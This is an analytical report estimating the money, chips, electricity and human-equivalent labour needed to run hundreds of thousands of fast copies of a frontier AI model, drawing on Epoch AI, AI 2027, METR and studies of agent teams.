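Known public programmes for AI computing are far smaller than these sums. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. The fund would cover about a twentieth of the up-front cost of the standard example. In 2024, India's government approved about $1.25 billion for a five-year national AI programme that includes computing. The whole amount would run the standard example for three or four days.

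The comparison shows how much these governments would have to scale up, but it is weak evidence of what they could pay, because they weren't trying to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that US spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and on the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon, each reached about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. The standard example at serving cost would take 0.40 to 0.46% of today's US GDP a year. By historical standards, the US government could therefore pay for the copies if it gave them the same priority as Apollo.

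However, both projects spent 0.4% only at their peak, and neither stayed there for long. The copies would cost that much every year they ran. Aschenbrenner was also writing about investment in building AI systems. A state that built its own capacity in a single year would spend 1.3 to 1.5% of GDP, more than three times the Apollo peak. If it spread the purchase over four years, its annual spending would stay below that peak, but it would then have to start paying to run the systems and replace worn-out chips.

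Aschenbrenner expects a government-led project to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. At $93,000 per chip, the cluster would hold more than twice as many chips as the standard example needs. It would still be too small to run a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would take five times as many chips as the standard example and cost $2.0 to $2.3 trillion up front.

The largest technology companies already spend enough each year to make the standard example look possible. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI says AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The chips and buildings for the standard example would take 57 to 66% of the $700 billion. The real share is somewhat higher, because part of that money goes on things like power contracts and leases for future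 data centres, according to Axios.

The $700 billion pays for equipment that lasts for years, while the $124 to $143 billion is the cost of using such equipment for one year. Dividing the second figure by the first therefore doesn't show that the copies need only a fifth of the industry's investment.

Technology companies spend more on AI equipment in a year than any government could easily raise for it, except those of the United States and perhaps China. Even that spending would buy enough equipment for only one or two standard examples a year, and only if the companies stopped building for anyone else. A state that wanted 200,000 fast copies would probably have to work through these companies, even if it could raise the money.

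## Are there enough chips and electricity?

The yearly bills apply only if enough chips are available to rent. At 3.8 chip-hours per million output tokens, writing 100 million tokens a second takes about 1.4 million GB300 chips. A gigawatt powers about 450,000 of these chips, so 1.4 million need about 3 gigawatts. Reading the input raises the count to between 1.6 and 2.2 million chips. If each copy runs at 500 tokens a second, the total is the 4.3 to 5.0 million chips worked out earlier, which need 9.6 to 11 gigawatts.

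Most of the world's AI chips are of other kinds, so a comparison needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second by the number an H100 can do. By this measure, a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026.

The table uses the same guess about the size of Mythos 5 as the yearly bills.

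| Copies and speed | GB300 chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Share of world capacity, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 at 10 times human speed | 0.4–0.5 million | 1.0–1.3 million | 0.9–1.2 GW | 5–6% |
| 1.7 million at six times (same text as the standard example) | 1.6–2.2 million | 4.0–5.5 million | 3.5–4.9 GW | 20–27% |
| 200,000 at 50 times (standard example) | 4.3–5.0 million | 10.8–12.4 million | 9.6–11 GW | 53–61% |
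| 1 million at 50 times | 22–25 million | 54–62 million | 48–55 GW | 270–310% |

In spring 2026, the standard example would have required more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, however much money the buyer had.

Counting memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. The standard example needs 35 to 40 million terabytes a second, about half of the 70 million that Epoch AI estimated for all the world's AI chips in March 2026. Both shares probably understate the difficulty, because many of those chips are older and installed in machines of eight, which would struggle to run a very large model at 500 tokens a second.

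A smaller model would remove most of the problem. If the model had a quarter of the parameters and used contexts of 100,000 tokens, the standard example would need only about 300,000 to 450,000 chips and at most a gigawatt.

### How many tokens could the world's chips write?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s made up about 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6 and that every user got at least 35 tokens a second. It then multiplied the corrected output of one rack by the number of racks.

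| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens a second, all chips | Standard example as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 0.5% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.7% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 20% |

The results differ by a factor of 40 because long inputs need far more computation to read and their caches use more memory. Epoch treated each request as a single exchange. An agent that can reuse most of its context between calls needs less prefill, so the figure for long inputs may be too low for such agents.

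Even 20% of these chips is far fewer than the 4.3 to 5.0 million in the first table, and the difference comes mostly from the model. At the shortest input length, a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second, so 250 racks (18,000 chips) could generate as much text as the standard example, but each copy would be slow. To reach 500 tokens a second per copy, at about four tokens per decode step, Kimi K2.6 would need around 2,000 racks (144,000 chips), which is still about 3% of what the guessed version of Mythos 5 needs.

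The guessed model's weights take up 20 times as much memory as Kimi K2.6's. It uses 40 times as many parameters per token and about seven times as much cache per token of context. The older GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so after loading 10 terabytes of weights it has room for the caches of only 29 copies, compared with 87 on a GB300 rack. If each rack holds its own set of weights, a GB200 rack generates about 2,600 tokens a second and a GB300 rack about 5,200.

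All 48,000 racks would then generate about 180 million tokens a second if they did nothing but decode. The standard example's output would use more than half of that capacity at ordinary speed. Producing it at 50 times human speed would require more chips than Nvidia had sold of both kinds.

Epoch's worldwide total is for an open model that scored eight points below GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that spring, on Epoch's capabilities index. It therefore doesn't show whether there are enough chips to run 200,000 copies of a frontier model. A state content with a model like Kimi K2.6 would have had enough chips.

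### Demand for the same chips

Other people already use most of this capacity, and they want more each year. Epoch estimates demand from several indirect measures.

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, probably counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million of these are output. The standard example would produce about three quarters as many output tokens as all of Google's products. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second, probably also including input. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year.

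Epoch also asked what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at the largest technology companies do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If about 14 million engineers worked at these rates, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. (One copy in the standard example writes 43 million tokens a day, as much as about 40 Meta employees use.)

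Epoch expected the supply of tokens from a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, compared with this tenfold growth. It concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun, which would raise the price of tokens from large models.

The comparison is rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produced these tokens are, so part of the tenfold growth may come from small models that need few chips. Providers have also changed their prices, which affects how much customers use. More efficient models reduce the need for chips when they replace larger ones on existing tasks, but increase it when they make new tasks worth paying for.

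Later figures suggest that supply has grown somewhat faster than Epoch expected in May. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A measure that counts only arithmetic can miss improvements in newer chips, because agents also depend on memory and the links between chips. Even so, growth of 4.6 times is less than half of a tenfold increase.

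Growth in the supply of new chips has also slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

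If these rates hold, the standard example will need a smaller share of the world's chips each year. But the buyer will still compete with customers whose demand seems to be growing faster than supply.

### Did *AI 2027* forecast the chips correctly?

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* depended on a rapid build-up of chips, and this part has held up well. In April 2025, Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

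Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two. Dean's estimate was of total production, so it is fairer to compare it with the 20 million sold. By that measure, it was about 10% too low.

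If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, sales since 2022 will reach about 50 million chips by the end of December 2026. About 40 million of those will be running, again assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Dean's figure of 40 million would then match the number in use but be a fifth below the number sold.

Dean's forecast for the leading company was also close. He forecast that it would have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch estimates that OpenAI grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million during 2025 and may roughly quadruple its capacity again in 2026. It would then have about 7 million by the end of 2026, which matches Dean's forecast for early 2027. The standard example needs 10.8 to 12.4 million H100-equivalents.

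Dean probably underestimated the electricity needed. He expected AI data centres to use 15 gigawatts in 2025, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts work out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 18 million H100-equivalents would need nearly 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* also supports a higher estimate. It calculated that 15 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips.

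### Where would the power come from?

The largest AI data centres use about a gigawatt each. According to Epoch AI, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses 1.1 gigawatts, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. A site with that much power, filled with GB300s, could run 200,000 copies at 10 times human speed. The standard example would need nine or ten such sites.

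No single site will be able to hold the whole standard example for some time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site could be large enough around the middle of 2029. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system would reach 9 gigawatts in 2030.

The copies don't all have to be in one place, however. Only chips that share a set of weights have to be close together, and the earlier estimate put a thousand fast copies on about 300 racks, which use around 50 megawatts. The 200,000 copies in the standard example would form 200 such groups, which need to exchange little except text. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so all the copies together write at most about 1.7 gigabits a second, which a fast home internet connection can carry.

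A copy could move between sites. The operator could send only the text, rather than the 115-gigabyte cache, and have a rack at the new site process it again. For a context of 500,000 tokens, this processing would take about six seconds, or somewhat longer with the work of comparing distant tokens included. Models that exchanged their internal results directly, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, would need much faster links between sites. A state might also prefer a few large sites for secrecy, since every site has to store the model's weights.

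Securing power and buildings for ten sites takes longer than filling them with chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. OpenAI, by contrast, took two years to go from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, which they will deliver over several years, though Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt running in 2026.

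OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it does, its entire fleet could just about run the standard example, leaving nothing for customers, training or experiments. Dean's leading company, which uses 10 gigawatts in December 2027, also needs most of its computing for other work.

### Who has the chips?

A state with the money would probably have to take capacity from someone else. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The standard example would have required at least three quarters of the five companies' combined capacity.

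The companies that develop frontier models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of these companies used in December 2025. The last column shows how many copies of the guessed model each company could have run at 50 times human speed if it had stopped all other work, assuming its chips suited the task as well as GB300s do.

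| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range | Copies at 50 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28,000–32,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26,000–29,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19,000–22,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16,000–18,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10,000–11,000 |

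All five together could have run about half of the standard example.

Other users had more than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of it probably ran the systems that choose posts and adverts for Google and Meta, served cloud customers, or ran open models and models for images, biology and robotics. A government could take chips from these users without stopping work on frontier models, but many of those chips would be older or less suitable.

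A company can acquire large amounts of computing quickly when the seller is willing. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby, for up to $15 billion a year. The standard example would take about 40 deals the size of Colossus 1, and sellers would run short of chips they were willing to give up long before the fortieth.

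Another option is to buy new chips. Chipmakers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since then, they reached about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. Two million of those were Google's own chips, based on Epoch's estimate of shipments from Broadcom, which supplies them. At that rate, a buyer who took every AI chip sold worldwide would have enough for the standard example in four or five months. One who got only a tenth of them would need nearly four years, or less if production kept growing.

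Outside the United States, the shortage is much worse. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Dean had expected China's share to be around 12%. A 10% share of the March 2026 total is about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200,000 copies at 10 times human speed but fewer than 40,000 at 50 times. Trade data suggest that more than $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $25,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy 120,000 chips, or about 1% of what the standard example needs.

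China's chips are also spread over smaller sites. Epoch estimates that a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Having smaller sites matters less for running copies than for training, since copies can run in many places.

All other countries together had about 18% of the total, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, in March 2026. Germany, the United Kingdom and France could not have run the standard example on the chips in their own countries, even if they had pooled their money to pay for it. They would have had to rent most of the capacity in the United States, where the government could decide it needed the chips itself.

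## How much work would the money buy?

Measured in tokens, the standard example looks like very cheap labour. Each copy produces as many tokens in an hour as 50 people do by thinking, so 200,000 copies match 10 million people working nonstop, or 42 million working 40 hours a week. The copies would cost $124 to $143 billion a year, or about $3,000 to $3,400 for each of those 42 million workers.

That comparison assumes that a copy uses no more tokens on a task than a person would, gets it right the first time and never has to wait. Today's agents do none of these things reliably, so the money would probably buy much less work than one would estimate from the token count.

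### Tokens per task

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted those tokens into workers in two ways. OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic suggested about 20 trillion, based on some 4 billion messages a day at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who call the models from their own software.

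A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. The second method uses software tasks from METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By this measure, the same 19 trillion tokens did the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. It covers only the tasks GPT-5 could already do.

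In the standard example, the AI copies write 8.6 trillion tokens a day, which is equivalent to the work of 36 million workers by the first method and 1.1 to 10.8 million by the second.

If the 19 trillion tokens are all output, OpenAI was already generating more than twice as many in 2025 as in the standard example, on about 4% of the chips. GPT-5 is probably much smaller than the guess for Mythos 5, and it ran at ordinary speed. Epoch AI also based its chip estimate on the arithmetic required, though it noted that memory is usually the limit when contexts are long. The same number of tokens can therefore represent very different amounts of work if different models generated them.

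Milkweed's *Compute as People* concludes that half an hour on an H100 equals one hour of expert work, but only on tasks that models already solve. In METR's study, about $80 of tokens at list prices did the work of 13 human hours. That is roughly $6 per human hour, about what Amazon's cloud service charged for half an hour on an H100.

Both of those prices are retail. At the long-term rent of $3.30 an hour for a GB300, an H100-equivalent costs only $1.32 an hour, so $6 would pay for more than four and a half hours. But the $6 includes the model provider's margin. If serving costs 15% of the list price, as in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, the provider spends about 92 cents, enough to rent an H100-equivalent for 0.7 hours. The two corrections nearly cancel out.

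Milkweed calculates that an estimated 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of expert work every hour, and compares this to a billion knowledge workers worldwide. The comparison slightly understates the chips' output because they run around the clock. Matching that output would take 34 million people working 40-hour weeks, or about 3% of the billion.

Applying the same ratio to the 10.8 to 12.4 million H100-equivalents in the standard example gives 22 to 25 million hours of work every hour, more than double even the estimate based on token count. The ratio comes from cheaper models running at ordinary speed, so it doesn't hold for a very large model running fast.

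Milkweed also cites token counts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts attempted too. In an eight-hour run, the average agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. Input made up 98.3% of the total, close to the 98% assumed in the yearly bills. For each measure of how many tokens an hour of human work takes, the table applies the standard example's cost of $39.40 to $45.20 per million output tokens. The *AI 2027* row uses that scenario's deduction of four to eight copies per programmer.

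| Basis | Output tokens per hour of human work | Hours of human work the standard example does each hour | Cost per hour of human work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed (10 tokens a second) | 36,000 | 10 million | $1.40–1.60 |
| Agents on RE-Bench, if they matched the experts | 62,000 | 5.8 million | $2.50–2.80 |
| *AI 2027* | 190,000–380,000 | 0.9–1.9 million | $7.50–17 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 100,000–1 million | 0.4–3.6 million | $4–45 |

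Even the highest of these costs is well below the $144 an hour at which METR valued an engineer's time.

Research may be near the expensive end. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the results of Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, which cost about $22 an hour each. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and closed 97% of a performance gap. The work cost about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of the same gap in a week.

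By the earlier estimate, the copies wrote 190 to 290 million tokens. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, and closing twice as much of the gap counts as twice as much work, the copies used between 560,000 and 860,000 tokens for each hour of human work they matched. This calculation is shaky because the last part of the gap may have been harder to close than the first, or the researchers may have been about to find the answer.

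### Failed attempts and checking

The cost figures that Milkweed takes from METR's study are for successful runs. A copy that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which doubles the cost of each finished task, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten. (The hardest tasks therefore cost far more than the table implies.)

Retrying works only if something shows which attempts failed. A programmer can run tests on code, and software can verify a formal proof, but most work costs more to check.

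Suppose people can check the copies' work in a tenth of the time they would need to do it themselves. At GPT-5's token use, the standard example does 360,000 to 3.6 million hours of human work every hour, so 36,000 to 360,000 people would have to be checking at any moment. On 40-hour weeks, that means employing 150,000 to 1.5 million checkers. At $144 an hour, they would cost $45 billion to $450 billion a year, which could easily exceed the bill for the copies. They would also be hard to find, because they would need to understand the work.

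Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, at a much smaller scale, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Copies can check each other's work instead, but this uses more tokens and helps only if they don't all miss the same errors.

### Waiting for programs and experiments

A copy in the standard example could write the 499,000 tokens of a RE-Bench run in under 17 minutes, but the agents took eight hours. At 70 tokens a second, writing would have taken only about a quarter of that time. The agents would have spent the rest reading or waiting for programs to finish.

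Idle time makes agents look cheap. Suppose that a researcher manages 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that each one writes 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time. At the list price of $15 per million output tokens, a year costs

50 × 70 × ¼ × 31.5 million seconds × $15 ÷ 1 million ≈ $414,000

This is about $8,000 per copy, and the whole group costs roughly as much as one well-paid employee. These figures leave out the cost of input. Including input raised the price per output token for Mythos 5 by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7, and the same increase would bring the total here to $1.0 to $1.5 million.

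Experiments could cost far more than the copies. If the researcher has 2,000 chips for experiments at $2 an hour, the chips cost $35 million a year, about 85 times the cost of the copies' output. If spending on experiments only equaled spending on output, each copy could rent about one H100 for the 18 hours a day that it spends waiting. It is unclear whether 50 unreliable researchers with one chip each would discover more than a few excellent ones with thousands of chips, and the value of adding copies depends heavily on the answer.

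Each copy in the standard example costs $620,000 to $715,000 a year instead of $8,000, so experiments would cost less relative to the copies. But even if experiments cost only five times as much as the copies, they would add $620 billion to $715 billion a year. *AI 2027* gives the copies an even smaller share of the company's computing.

Running the copies faster means they spend a larger share of each task waiting. Take an hour-long task in which a copy writes for 15 minutes at 70 tokens a second and waits for 45. At 500 tokens a second, the writing takes 2 minutes but the waiting still takes 45. The copy finishes the task only 1.3 times as fast and spends less than 5% of the time writing. To keep 200,000 copies writing at every moment, an operator would need about 4.5 million tasks in progress.

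The operator would pay nothing for an idle copy except the storage of its cache, because the chips can serve other copies in the meantime. If the 200,000 copies wrote for only a quarter of the time, the bill would fall to between $31 billion and $36 billion a year. They would also produce only a quarter of the text, so the cost of each task would stay the same.

Waiting also limits how much an organisation can speed up. If its researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, writing code ten times faster increases their output by about 80%. Writing it 50 times faster increases their output by 96%, and no increase in writing speed can more than double their output unless they change how they work. They probably would, for example by planning experiments more carefully and running fewer of them.

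*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that AI progress would double if everyone at the company worked about five times faster. It says the AI Futures Project's model implies a figure of around eight times. Anthropic is more pessimistic, estimating that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it has observed. In each estimate, progress speeds up much less than the people or copies doing the work.

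### Do more copies get more done?

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use up to 100 copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The copies worked independently, in several small teams or in one large team. Team members shared findings on a forum and had no manager. The 12 tasks included writing fast programs for AI chips and completing mathematical proofs. Most copies worked for 12 hours. Software scored every attempt, and only the best score counted.

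Independent copies soon stopped adding much. The first 50 brought between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 brought. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

average score + a(N) × standard deviation

where a(N) grows very slowly. It is 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. By the same formula it would be about 4.5 for 200,000, so 2,000 times as many attempts would raise the best score by only two more standard deviations. Even that is probably too generous, because on 9 of the 12 tasks the formula predicted a better result from 100 attempts than any copy achieved.

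When 100 copies were split into ten teams of ten, the best team scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 independent copies, and it scored higher on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the task of completing proofs, it scored 54.8 out of 100, against 19.0 for the best independent copy. A single team of 100 scored worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, and worse than a single team of 64. The 100 members may have copied each other until they were all pursuing the same solution. The forum's index may also have hurt the larger teams, since it showed them only the newest and unread posts.

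More time for each copy helped very little. On one task, the average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. A copy at twice the speed could write as much in six hours as these copies wrote in 12, so this is weak evidence that extra speed would be wasted on some tasks. (The copies knew that they had 12 hours, and might have paced themselves differently with six.)

In one of the experiments, a team of 100 copies writing programs for AI chips needed 40 H200 chips to run the model and 100 H100s to test the programs. On a geophysics task, the scorer accepted one submission every 36 minutes, enough time for a copy in the standard example to write more than a million tokens.

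In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of having coding agents work in teams. The agents had to rebuild 200 programs by running each one and reading its documentation, without seeing the original code. In each team, a lead agent handed out work to others and combined the results. Teams scored higher than one agent working alone but cost three to seven times as much, and in most arrangements they took longer to finish. Teams that shared out only the planning scored as well as teams that shared out every stage, at half the cost.

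Samway and colleagues then gave a lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol up to 16 workers running Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model. Adding planners kept raising the score, which was 3.2% above the solo agent's with two planners and 7.1% above it with 16. Adding workers to write or test code stopped helping after the fourth. Extra planners helped because each could investigate a different part of the unknown program. On a second set of tasks, where the agents received an outline of the code, dividing the code-writing among workers helped most. So the best use of extra copies depends on which part of the job is slowing it down.

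The largest of these experiments, reported in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of task. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol chose their own work and merged it into a shared project, with a limit of six hours. On the five hardest programs, one copy passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 32 copies passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. On the document converter pandoc, one copy passed 33.9%, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so the last eightfold increase in copies added about four percentage points.

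Extra copies also saved time. On pandoc, 128 copies had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight copies needed an hour and a half, so 16 times as many copies cut the time to a third.

Zhan and colleagues found gains at 1,024 copies, while Wang and colleagues found losses at 100, probably partly because the tasks differed. Different copies can write different parts of a large program, but a search for the single fastest program is harder to divide. The model matters too. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams lost their advantage on several tasks because a single copy already did well.

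We can't infer much from these results about 200,000 copies. The largest team was about 200 times smaller, the tasks lasted at most 12 hours, and software could score all of them. Wang and colleagues used about 95,000 hours of agents' time over more than 8,000 runs, which 200,000 copies would get through in half an hour. A state would also split its copies across tasks. It could form 20,000 teams of ten and give each a different problem. The returns would then depend on how many useful problems it could find and whether anyone could combine the answers. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that this could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

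### The largest deployments so far

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* This is the largest known group of copies working on one organisation's own research, and 15% of the number in the standard example.

It is much smaller in tokens. If all 30,000 agents wrote without pause at 60 tokens a second, they would produce 1.8 million tokens a second, less than 2% of the standard example's output. They probably write far less than that. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens for each decision, it averages 12 tokens a second, and the group produces about 0.4% of the standard example's output. That would cost around $200 million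 a year at the guessed serving cost for Mythos 5, or about $1 billion if the agents never paused.

People still direct this work. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. People were involved in every area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic has automated much of the monitoring, though. Software screens every action before an agent takes it, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. This monitoring mainly checks for dangerous behaviour, so it doesn't replace people who can judge the quality of the research.

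Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts Meta employees' token use at 73.7 trillion in 30 days, somewhat above the 60 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate of demand. Most of Meta's tokens must have been input, so its output was probably around 1% of the output in the standard example, even though some employees were competing on an internal leaderboard of token use.

AI chips will soon be able to run much larger groups of agents. An October 2026 report, which Epoch AI summarises on the same page, estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Based on the guess about Mythos 5, the world's chips in March 2026 could have run 6 to 8 million copies of it at six times human speed. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that number will reach a similar level, 33 to 45 million, by the end of 2027. Even 33 million is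 more than a thousand times the number of agents on Anthropic's platform.

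## Will running the copies get cheaper?

Running a model as good as today's best will probably get much cheaper within a few years, but running whichever model is best at the time may not get cheaper at all, because developers keep building larger ones. A state that waited could therefore run copies as capable as Mythos 5 for much less money, but by then other states and companies would have better models.

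### The price of a fixed level of ability

Researchers usually track the price of a given level of AI performance by choosing a score on a benchmark (a standard test) and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Using this method, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* attributes to Epoch an overall factor of 50 per year, rising to 200 after January 2024.

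Those are prices per token, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if it generates many of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the older price data are poor evidence because they don't account for models that reason at length. The data are also vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test questions appear in a model's training data.

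Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the first problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. They estimated that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for science questions and mathematics between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate for programming was similar but was based on only 21 data points. When they included every model, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

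In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Emberson and Roodman estimated the same rate for the cost of completing tasks since 2023, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in price. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into one measure of ability, then estimated how the list price of a given level of ability changed across all the models on sale. That price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell because newer models offered more ability for similar money, while the average price of the models on sale rose slightly.

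| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, older figure | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | up to March 2025 | 9–900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | since 2023 | 13 times |
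| Zhu | List price per token at a given ability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (95% interval 1.1–2.4) |

Part of the gap arises because the methods track different prices. Zhu's main figure averages over the whole market, whereas a state buying copies would want the cheapest model that is good enough. But even the prices of the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the ability required. The period probably matters too, since half of the decline in Zhu's data came in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

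Zhu's list prices also leave out discounts for cached input, which makes up most of what agents read. Zhu's formula would show a 20% price cut between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the total price of running an agent fell by a third or more.

Contamination could make all these declines look faster than they were. Zhu found signs consistent with it in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked, and removing those six lowered the main estimate from 1.7 to 1.4 times a year. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in mid-2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

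### Cheaper tokens or fewer tokens?

A task can get cheaper without its tokens getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell about threefold while token use fell 8.6-fold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

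The standard example holds the number of tokens fixed, so switching its copies from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 would have nearly tripled the bill at list prices, though the copies would have solved far more problems. A state that wanted only the original amount of work could have run about a ninth as many copies and paid a third of the original bill.

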